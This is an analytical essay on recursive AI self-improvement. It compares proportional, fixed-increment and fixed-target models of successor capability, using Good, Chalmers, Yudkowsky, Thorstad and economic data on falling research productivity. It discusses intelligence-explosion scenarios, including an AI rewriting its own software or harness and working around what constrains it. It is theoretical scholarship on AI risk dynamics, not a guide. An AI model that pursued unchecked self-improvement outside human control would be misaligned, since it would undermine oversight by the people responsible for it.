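# How much smarter an AI can make its successor: proportional, fixed-increment and fixed-target models of self-improvement

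## The question and the three models

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. This has already partly begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a laboratory that hands a growing share of AI development to its own AI. How far the process can go depends on how a system's ability affects the size of the improvement it makes when it builds its successor. A builder that is twice as good might make twice the improvement, or it might make the same improvement as any other competent builder. Or the successor's level might have little to do with the builder's ability, because it is set by the training data or by the tests used to judge the successor during training.

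The statistician I. J. Good stated the idea in its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines. It could therefore design even better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

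That argument leaves the size of each improvement unspecified. Suppose the first successor gains 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every successor is better than the machine that built it, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

### The improvement function

Write C(0) for the capability of the starting system, C(1) for the capability of its successor, and C(n) for the capability of the nth successor. One trip round the loop, in which a system helps to produce the next, is a generation. The improvement function g is the rule that gives the capability of the next system from the capability of the system that builds it:

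C(n+1) = g(C(n))

In the proportional (or multiplicative) model, each system makes a successor that is better than itself by the same percentage. The rule is g(C) = mC, with m above 1, so capability compounds like interest and reaches mⁿ × C(0) after n generations.

In the fixed-increment (or additive) model, a system with capability C builds a successor with capability g(C) = C + d, where d is the same however capable the builder is. After n generations, capability is C(0) + nd.

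The fixed-target model has successors approach a level T that something other than the builder's ability sets. They may reach it in one step, so that g(C) = T. Picture a system whose whole job is to fetch a standard dataset and run a standard training recipe on it. Once the system is competent enough to do this properly, extra cleverness does nothing for the successor. Alternatively, each generation may close a fixed share s of the remaining gap, with s between 0 and 1:

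g(C) = C + s(T − C)

After n generations, capability is T − (1 − s)ⁿ × (T − C(0)). The builder's capability still matters in this version, because the successor starts from that level. But a more capable builder doesn't change T, and the gains shrink towards zero as systems approach it.

The three models differ in how the gain, g(C) − C, changes with ability. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes the loop as A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)), where A is ability and f is the gain. The gain rises in proportion to ability under proportional growth and stays constant under fixed increments. When each generation closes a fixed share of the gap to a target T, the gain falls linearly as ability rises and reaches zero at T.

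The three models also differ in what happens to a head start. Suppose one company begins with a system one point better than its rival's. If each generation adds 10 per cent, the lead grows to 1.1 points and then 1.21. If each adds 10 points, the lead stays at one point. If each closes a fifth of the gap to a common target, the lead shrinks to 0.8 and then 0.64, and if both reach the target in one step, it disappears. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) builds a theory on a closely related test of whether a small improvement grows or fades over successive development cycles.

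These models assume a capability scale, a way to assign numbers to systems of different ability. The choice of scale can change which model fits, because a constant percentage gain on one scale is a constant number of points on its logarithm.

### A worked example

In this example, all three models start at 100. Each generation, the proportional rule adds 10 per cent, the fixed-increment rule adds 10 points, and the fixed-target rule closes one fifth of the gap to 150.

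| Generation | 10% more | 10 points more | One fifth of the gap to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 120 | 118 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 130 | 124.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 150 | 133.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 200 | 144.6 |

The models give identical results after one generation. After ten, the proportional system is adding more than 23 points per generation, while the fixed-target system, now near its target, is adding just over one.

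Now suppose that any measurement of capability can be off by five points either way, which would be generous for most tests of AI. A reading anywhere from 116 to 123 after two generations fits all three rules. A reading of 129 after three generations still does. Only at the fifth generation do the ranges for proportional growth and fixed increments come apart completely. (A target of 110 that systems reach in one step is easier to spot, because the second successor comes out no better than the first.)

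Real cases are harder because the analyst doesn't know the rules in advance. A fixed-target model has two adjustable numbers, T and s, and if the target is distant, its early gains can look like fixed increments. If T is 1,000 and each generation closes one ninetieth of the gap, the first gain is again 10 points, and after ten generations the system stands at 195.1, compared with 200 for pure fixed increments. Those results would be hard to tell apart on a benchmark. Ord similarly concludes that a limited stretch of data can neither confirm explosive growth nor rule it out without strong assumptions about the form of the rule, because measurements of intelligence are rough and small differences near a borderline change the outcome completely.

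So fitting a curve to a few generations of AI systems is not enough to tell which of the three models is right. We also have to look at how builders produce successors and which steps a better builder could do better.

### How one AI system helps to build another

Today's leading AI systems are large language models. Each is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, using a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes enormous quantities of books, web pages and source code and learns to predict how each passage continues, as training adjusts the weights slightly after each error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a verifier judges the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated attempts more likely. The verifier may be a set of tests for a computer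 program, a proof checker for mathematics, a reward model (a second network that scores outputs) or the model itself.

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. More compute generally produces a better model, but so do better methods. Researchers track improvements in methods through algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times per year. This figure is based on a narrow measure of capability, how well a model predicts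 text. They say a fuller account would include what models can do with their training and how the savings vary with model size.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that triples both has nine times the effective compute. This matters for self-improvement because an AI that finds better algorithms can raise effective compute even if no one builds more chips.

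A system can contribute to its successor in several ways, most visibly by writing code. Training a large model takes a great deal of ordinary software engineering, from data processing to the programs that coordinate thousands of chips, and coding agents (models that write and run software on their own) now do much of it.

Data is less visible and may matter as much. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that developers pretrain models on selected code from public repositories, and that coding agents increasingly work on such repositories alongside people. GitHub, the largest host of software projects, reported 7.38 billion contributions of code in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Stronger models also help to prepare the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The current model therefore helps produce some of the text and many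 of the exercises used to train the next one.

An AI can also help by running experiments, since AI research consists largely of trying a change on a small model, measuring the result and deciding what to try next. According to Anthropic, by mid-2026 Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment someone else had specified, but people were still much better at choosing goals. Finding better algorithms is the contribution closest to Good's picture of a machine designing machines. Ord's early examples include AI systems that found better procedures for adjusting a network's weights and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which neural networks do constantly. AI could also help to design chips, or rewrite its own harness, the program that prepares a model's inputs and runs its tools.

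Greater ability helps more with some of these contributions than with others. Once a program that runs a known training recipe is free of bugs, even a genius can't make it more correct, though they might make it faster. The search for new algorithms has no obvious limit on how much ability can help, but it may well get harder as the easy discoveries are made.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

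The term "recursive self-improvement" has lasted, but people use it to mean several incompatible things. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collects decades of attempts to name the idea and finds that most of the other terms were never used again after being coined.

The narrowest meaning of "recursive self-improvement" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. Lermen points out in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Yudkowsky in 2008 meant a single AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. A company that employs a hundred thousand AI researchers to train a new model is doing something else, and Lermen thinks the difference changes some of the main consequences.

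Common usage has moved a long way from there. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the phrase in May to early signs, described by Anthropic, that AI was speeding up AI research. In an essay a month later, Anthropic reserved the phrase for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and added that no such system existed yet. Cunningham records that Clark, who co-wrote the essay, has elsewhere distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds. A note from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes other writers who require feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising.

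Under Sunehag's test, a system makes a "recursive gain" if it helps build a successor that is more efficient at the next round of improvement, meaning that the successor needs less work for a step of similar size or takes a bigger step with the same resources. Self-improvement counts as recursive only if such gains continue from one successor to the next.

Cunningham and colleagues understandably gave up on the phrase as a technical term, but a broad sense of it is still useful. Ord applies it to every loop in which AI helps to improve AI, including loops where people do almost all the work and loops whose gains soon fade. Comparing the three models requires this broad sense, because a definition that required acceleration would rule out fixed increments and fixed targets before anyone had looked at the evidence.

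### Whether, how much and how fast

Part of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether AI can do all AI research, how large a gain each generation makes, and how fast the gains arrive. Answering one of them does not answer the other two.

Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Full automation in this sense is not enough for runaway progress, though some writers, including Good, treat it as sufficient. A laboratory with no human researchers could produce smaller and smaller improvements if ideas become harder to find or if it runs short of some input, such as computing power for experiments. Its improvement function could have any of the three shapes. Strong feedback also does not require full automation. In Burtsev's model,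 people can keep a substantial role as long as the development process tests and adopts the AI's contributions efficiently.

Speed is separate from g, which does not include generation time, the calendar time that one generation takes. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), calls the growth of intelligence and the growth of speed logically independent, so either could explode without the other. On a calendar, fixed increments look like acceleration if they arrive more and more often, and proportional gains can look like stagnation if they take longer and longer to arrive.

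Sunehag observes that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each comparable improvement takes more work, because more people and machines are doing the work. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth on benchmark charts is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvements are amplifying themselves. More money and chips can produce a steep curve even when feedback is weak, and a loop with strong feedback can start too slowly for anyone to notice.

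### One laboratory, several improvement functions

Different parts of AI development could also follow different models. Ord considers an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own harness while the underlying AI model stays the same, and expects some improvement followed by a plateau. This fits the fixed-target model, where the unchanged AI model determines the target T. Loops that improve pretraining change the AI model itself, so this particular ceiling does not apply to them.

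Different models may also fit different kinds of ability. Reinforcement learning has plenty of training signal in areas such as programming, where a verifier can score answers cleanly. Ord suggests that where no verifier can do this, performance may level off even with unlimited computing power. Cunningham and colleagues raise the related possibility that AI gets steadily better at the narrow skills involved in optimising AI while its broader, economically valuable abilities improve much less. Measurements of the narrow skills might then show proportional gains in the same year that measurements of the broad ones show a plateau.

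The target can also move. Burtsev models a research paradigm with a finite limit, near which further progress becomes very hard, and notes that a major architectural or scientific advance may raise that limit. For example, a series of systems might approach 150 until a new architecture raises the target to 200 and progress resumes. Over a long enough period, several such climbs in a row would look like steady growth. If outsiders or luck supply each new architecture, the loop is still approaching a level that it does not set. But if the systems find the architectures themselves, and better systems find better ones, the series of plateaus can add up to proportional growth.

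## The case for proportional gains

Proportional growth requires that better systems find better designs, and that the designs improve as fast as the designers. Good's 1965 argument covers only the first requirement. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at everything intellectual, so it would surpass them at design too. Chalmers adds that if people designed the first such machine, then a machine that is better than people at design can design something better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on until people are far behind.

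If the argument works, it shows that g(C) is greater than C. This is also true under the fixed-increment rule, and under the fixed-target rule when C is below T.

Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had come closer to a claim about the size of the gains. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good acknowledged that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, as some businesses are, but he doubted that there was such a limit. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

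The Newton comparison concerns how hard it is to increase intelligence near one point on the scale. It doesn't show how hard the next step of that size would be, or how much of the work a machine Newton could do. Good also left these questions open in 1965. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess what principles they would use.

### Chalmers's three premises

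Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. In his notation, "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
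3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He makes an exception in all three for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build successors.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. These arguments support the claim that the loop can start, but they don't address the improvement function.

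The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Nor is brain simulation, because past a certain point a more accurate simulation is only a closer copy of the same brain. Machine learning does seem extendible, since people can usually improve a learning algorithm or train for longer.

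Extending a method modestly is enough to get from AI to AI+. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit, and Chalmers replied in 2012 that he had never needed one that did. His third premise rests on his expectation that smarter systems will keep finding new methods, not on extendible ones. Someone who believes in a fixed target can therefore accept the first two premises, provided the target lies somewhat above human level.

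### The proportionality thesis

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If AI(0) creates the first AI+ system, AI(1), and AI(1) is more intelligent than AI(0) by δ, the thesis implies that AI(1) can create a system better by δ than the best AI(0) could create. That system is AI(2), and the same argument then applies to it.

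If the difference δ is a number of points, the argument supports only the fixed-increment model. Chalmers sees that a long series of such steps might not add up to superintelligence, so he treats δ as a ratio and supposes that some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times, would count as AI++. The number of generations needed is then the logarithm of 100 to the base δ, rounded up. If each system is 10 per cent better than the last, δ is 1.1 and it takes 49 generations to reach AI++.

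| Gain in the first generation | Generations to reach 100 times the start, same percentage each time | Generations to reach 100 times the start, same number of points each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 49 | 990 |
| 100% | 7 | 99 |

Fixed increments also eventually produce AI++, but a fixed percentage does so in fewer generations. Chalmers needs that speed for AI++ to follow AI+ within decades, though he doesn't need the percentage to rise.

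He also gives a formal version. For any capacity G, he considers the highest level of G that a given system could build into another system. This is the improvement function g, with G as the capability scale. The thesis requires that the ratio g(C)/C never fall as C rises, so if one builder is twice as capable as another, its best successor must be at least twice as capable as the other's. In the proportional model the ratio is always m. In the fixed-increment model it is 1 + d/C, which falls as C rises. With increments of 10 points, a builder at 100 produces a successor at 110, and a builder at 200 produces one at 210, which is only 1.91 times as capable as the first successor.

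Economists would describe this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. In these terms, the thesis is that the successor's capability has an elasticity of at least one with respect to the builder's.

The thesis alone does not ensure that successors improve. Suppose every system can build a successor only 90 per cent as capable as itself. Doubling a builder's capability would still double its successor's, so the thesis holds even though each system is less capable than the last. Chalmers must therefore also assume that people can already build something more capable than themselves. The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers points out that an argument of this kind that succeeds on one measure will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, so he restricts his to measures that fit our intuitions.

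### Turing and the average person

Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the thesis. He thinks a 10 per cent increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a next increase of more than 10 per cent. He supports this by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

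Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing. Easy discoveries are still available early in a field, so a sceptic would also expect large returns to ability at that point. Thorstad doesn't dispute that the proportionality thesis held at some moment in the history of AI, but he denies that it will keep holding through a long series of self-improvements, and one early observation can't settle that.

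He also argues that the example slides between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed what he designed. Nor does it help to talk only about design ability. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between him and an average person was small. His work is itself a reason to think the gap was large. (There is a further problem with the arithmetic: if the average person's design counts as zero, no ratio between the two designs exists, and the example can't tell us whether the returns were proportionate.)

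The best reply is to defend a weaker thesis. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems, one value of δ and enough generations to reach superintelligence. He can also let G be programming ability, or design ability itself, instead of general intelligence, which answers Thorstad's objection about brilliant people who were not Turing. Turing's computers designed nothing, but coding agents now do some of the work of AI research, so researchers can look for the effect in machines instead of inferring it from Turing alone.

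This repairs the argument's logic, but it still stretches a comparison between two people over 49 generations. Thorstad is right that the Turing example provides almost no evidence about the later generations. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case, and he names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he said that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of intelligence space, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on them.

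### Intelligence as a chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the same problem as a question about investment. An AI can use its mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which allow it to do more mental work. Yudkowsky calls the yield on this investment the return on cognitive reinvestment. If the return is high enough, each round of improvement makes a larger one possible.

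He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. As the team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron level rose each time and then levelled off. Once k passed 1, the level kept rising. At k = 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

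Yudkowsky doesn't connect k to an improvement function, but the two connect naturally if a neutron stands for an improvement rather than a level of capability. Then k is the size of each gain divided by the size of the one before. In the worked example in the first section, the proportional system gains 10 points, then 11, then 12.1, so k is 1.1. The fixed-increment system gains 10 every time, so k is exactly 1. The system approaching a target of 150 gains 10, then 8, then 6.4, so k is 0.8. In general, k equals m in the proportional model and 1 − s in the version of the fixed-target model that closes a share s of the gap.

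Yudkowsky sketches what each range of k might look like. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more computing. If w units of mental work yield log(w) units of improvement, reinvesting that improvement gives log(w + log(w)), and the sequence soon levels off. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, it runs 4.605, 4.650, 4.651. In the "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1, as it has roughly been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the rate of economic growth. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, for instance by rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories.

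None of this establishes what k is for AI, and Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy. Fermi could calculate in advance that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers because he understood uranium and neutrons. Nobody has a comparable theory of cognitive algorithms. There is also no reason why k should stay the same from one generation to the next, as the proportional model requires.

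### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's evidence for a high return comes from the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection turned the small-brained *Australopithecus* into *Homo erectus*, and *Homo erectus* into *Homo sapiens*. If each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, the second transition should have taken far longer than the first, perhaps ten times as long, but it didn't. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" but says that a fuller analysis leads to roughly the same conclusion.

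He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better neural circuitry. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so he expects it to grow much faster than we have.

Natural selection's skill as a designer stays roughly constant as animals become smarter, so the fossil record is evidence of how hard it is for a designer of constant skill to produce smarter animals. If such a designer made steady progress, a designer whose skill was rising ought to make accelerating progress. This is a reasonable argument against the fizzle, but it doesn't show how much faster a better designer goes, and we can't use it to determine whether k is slightly or well above 1.

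Even the steady progress is open to question. Yudkowsky, in *New report*, the post that announced the paper, notes that selection pressure was probably increasing over the same period, so steady gains might have required more and more search. Part of the gap between people and chimpanzees may also come from a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge, which wouldn't repeat in later generations. And only an intelligent species can study its own fossils, so evolving intelligence would look feasible to any species that investigated, even if evolution almost never produces it.

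Yudkowsky takes the growth in brain size as a sign that each extra gram of brain was becoming more beneficial to survival and reproduction, presumably because evolution was improving the brain's wiring. The growth does not measure how much intelligence each extra gram added. In AI, better algorithms could make extra computing power more productive, much as better wiring made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, and that would help to keep k from falling. But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, the curve for evolution almost certainly differs from the curve for engineers.

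### More intelligent but no better at design

Suppose a laboratory's new model is better than its predecessor at law, medicine and history but no better at designing AI. If the proportionality thesis is about general intelligence, this case is a counterexample. Chalmers can avoid it by measuring design ability instead, but then the new model scores the same as the old one. We should expect the new model, given the same resources, to build nothing better than the old one could have built.

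Being good at something can also differ from being good at producing others who are good at it. Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher would produce even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers, and there is probably a limit to what a brain can absorb. Such a limit fits a fixed-target model, with T set by the pupils. Chalmers grants that a defender could reply that AI design is different, since a designer can change the learner itself, but he thinks the comparison deserves some thought.

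Another drawback of choosing design ability as the scale is that the self-improvement loop then leaves out the abilities most people care about, such as doing science or waging war. Chalmers replies that these only need to follow design ability loosely, so that a large enough rise in design ability always brings some rise in the others. If a hundredfold improvement in science required a thousandfold improvement in design, proportional growth at 10 per cent per generation would take 73 generations instead of 49, which is slower but still an explosion. But if scientific ability stops responding to design ability at some point, AI could keep getting better at building AI without getting much better at anything else.

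### Better designers with harder problems

In the other difficult case, design skill does rise with each generation, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Thorstad attributes this to the problems rather than the researchers, so using AI researchers wouldn't remove the difficulty.

Gains can stay proportional as improvement gets harder, as long as skill keeps pace with difficulty. Suppose that skill rises in step with capability, and that each generation's percentage gain is proportional to skill divided by difficulty. A system at 100 produces a successor 10 per cent more capable. When its descendants reach 200, they have twice the skill. If a given percentage gain has become twice as hard, the changes cancel out and the next gain is again 10 per cent. If it has become four times as hard, the gain falls to 5 per cent, which at 200 is still 10 points. Growth that continues in this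 way follows the fixed-increment model. If difficulty rises faster still, the gains shrink in points as well.

Chalmers's argument requires skill to keep pace with difficulty, so it is neither refuted by evidence that discoveries get harder nor supported by evidence that better researchers discover more. Two arguments suggest that skill might keep pace. Chalmers thinks that a capable designer can sometimes see a promising kind of design some way off and move straight to it, rather than improving a system by small steps. Yudkowsky observes that an intelligent agent tries to get round whatever is holding it back, whereas a uranium pile does nothing about the rod that absorbs its neutrons. These are good reasons to expect that greater skill will make some hard problems easier, but they don't establish whether doubling skill can overcome a doubling of difficulty, let alone a quadrupling.

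### What a defender must show about machine learning

Thorstad argues that the evidence from machine learning counts against proportional gains. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to training runs to predict how a model's errors fall as they increase its size, data or training compute. In the leading versions, he says, the returns fall short even of the proportionality that Chalmers needs. This is a problem for anyone who expects proportional gains from more chips and data alone. But these laws describe the effect of putting more into a given method, while Chalmers's thesis is about a better designer changing the method. A defender of the thesis therefore has to show that more capable systems make larger improvements to the methods, and that these are large enough to make up for the weak returns to everything else.

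An obvious test is to give two AI systems of different ability the same starting code, data, compute and time, and have each build a successor. Researchers would have to score the successors on their ability to build AI, because better scores in law or history would not show how well they could build the next generation. One generation would probably not be enough to distinguish the proportional rule from the fixed-increment rule. If the builders score 100 and 200, a proportional gain of 10 per cent gives successors at 110 and 220, while a fixed gain of 10 points gives 110 and 210. A measurement error of 5 per cent would hide the difference. After ten generations, the stronger line would score about 519 under the proportional rule and 300 under the fixed-increment rule, a gap much larger than the measurement error. Each generation would have to use the same amount of compute, because otherwise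 researchers could not tell whether the gains came from better design or more chips.

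## The case for fixed or shrinking gains

Improvements may become so much harder to find that each AI adds only as many points to its successor as the previous builder did, or fewer, even if it is a better designer. Chalmers raised the shrinking case as an objection to his own argument, suggesting that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

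### What shrinking gains add up to

If the first system is at 100, these percentages put its first successor at 110, the second at 115.5, the third at 118.4 and the fourth at 119.9. The infinite product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … is about 1.214, so no successor is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first system. The process never reaches the hundredfold gain that Chalmers used to illustrate superintelligence.

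Gains can also shrink towards zero while their total grows without limit. Suppose the first generation adds 10 points, the second 10/2, the third 10/3 and the nth 10/n. The third and fourth gains together add more than 5 points, and so do the next four, the next eight, and each later batch twice as long as the one before. Capability therefore eventually passes any given level.

| Generation | Percentage gain halves each time | 10/n points | 10 points every time |
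|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115.5 | 115 | 120 |
| 3 | 118.4 | 118.3 | 130 |
| 10 | 121.3 | 129.3 | 200 |
| 100 | 121.4 | 151.9 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 121.4 | 174.9 | 10,100 |

The halving rule and the 10/n rule stay within half a point of each other for three generations, although only the halving rule has a ceiling. The lack of a ceiling may matter little in practice, because capability takes 12,367 generations to double under the 10/n rule.

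McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, since a system counts as the next in the line only if it beats its creator by at least a minimum step, δ. That keeps the argument valid but leaves open whether designers will keep managing steps of that size. Chalmers also argued that even if the quality of thinking had almost reached its limit, systems could still become faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

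### Falling research productivity

Economists have measured how much harder improvements become as a field advances. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever. To test this, the four economists divided growth by research effort in several fields. They measured effort as research and development spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

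Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. In the 2017 working paper that preceded the published study, the economists added up research spending at Intel, Fairchild, Samsung and dozens of other chip and equipment makers. They found that research effort had risen 18-fold by 2014 while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed roughly the same, so research productivity had fallen by about 6.8 per cent a year. The factor depends on whose research is counted. Their narrowest industry-wide measure, which weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors, gives a factor of 8, and a broader one gives 26.

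Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year in work on raising crop yields (corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat), and at a similar rate in work on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85 per cent of firms, by around 10 per cent a year on average, though these figures come from company accounts, where the data are poorer.

The economy keeps inventing new technologies, from steam power to electricity to the semiconductor, but these have not made up for the decline in research productivity among older ones. Bloom and colleagues found that, across the whole US economy, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed by a little under half. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41.

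These results all concern percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement, and they say that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the working paper, asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark. The choice of benchmark determines whether researchers appear to have become less or more productive. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Over that period, each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell 18-fold, but their contribution measured in transistors added to a chip per year rose more than 160,000-fold.

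The chip data are strong evidence against a constant percentage gain per researcher, but they are not evidence that each researcher adds a constant or shrinking number of transistors. The industry as a whole still achieved proportional growth in transistor counts for more than four decades, because it kept hiring more researchers.

### When the researchers are AI systems

An 18-fold rise in effort over about 21 doublings means each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. The chip industry recruited them from outside, but in a self-improvement loop the AI being improved also does some of the research, so progress can enlarge the research force. A more capable model can take on work its predecessor couldn't do, and a more efficient model allows the same chips to run more copies.

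If AI research gets harder at the rate chip research did, self-improvement could sustain a constant percentage gain without outside help, provided each doubling of capability raised effective research effort by 14 per cent. If each doubling raised effort by more than that, the percentage gain would grow. This is the best reply to the claim that falling research productivity proves self-improvement must fizzle out.

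But the 14 per cent figure is for chips. The economy-wide data are less encouraging, since growth slowed despite a 23-fold increase in research effort, and we can't assume that AI algorithms resemble chips. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so quickly because research effort rose so sharply. If difficulty depends on how far a field has advanced, adding many more AI researchers would bring discoveries sooner, but the field would also reach the hard problems sooner.

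The extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of 0.75, doubling the number of researchers increases their output by only 68 per cent. Bloom and colleagues leave this adjustment out of their main results, partly because duplication may matter less when a research force expands gradually. It may matter more with AI labour, which could expand very suddenly and would include many copies of the same model.

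### Thorstad's four obstacles

Thorstad draws on the same economic work and compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish caught live in shallow water and take the bait readily, while those that remain are shrewder and live deeper. He cites drug research, where a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted spending yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

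He accepts that this is little obstacle to research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. But he disputes the claim that AI will improve by many orders of magnitude, because even a mild decline in research productivity compounds over that distance. If productivity fell by 5 per cent in each generation, the same effort would produce only about a twelfth as much after 49 generations, which is how many Chalmers's argument requires if each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent.

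Thorstad grants that AI would ease one cause of the decline. Human researchers have to absorb more and more existing knowledge before they can add to it, and machines are good at that. He also says in a footnote that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research input produces, and is compatible with AI supplying more or better input. This concession is significant because once research input can grow, we can't tell whether the gains will shrink just from ideas getting harder to find.

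His argument from bottlenecks doesn't depend on ideas at all. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's work and can do nothing about the rest, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and for a part that runs s times faster it gives:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

Making that part 10 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 5.3. Another tenfold improvement raises this to 9.2, and a third only to 9.9. Further improvements of the same size add almost nothing to the overall speed. Thorstad expects something similar in AI, where better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations as well as clever designs.

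The formula assumes that the process stays the same, but engineers can often replace a slow component or find a method that doesn't need it, and a more capable AI might be better at finding such methods. A bottleneck that only causes delay, such as a three-year wait for a new chip factory, doesn't make the next advance smaller. Bottlenecks shrink the gains only when they restrict what a builder can do in each generation, for example by limiting the compute available for experiments.

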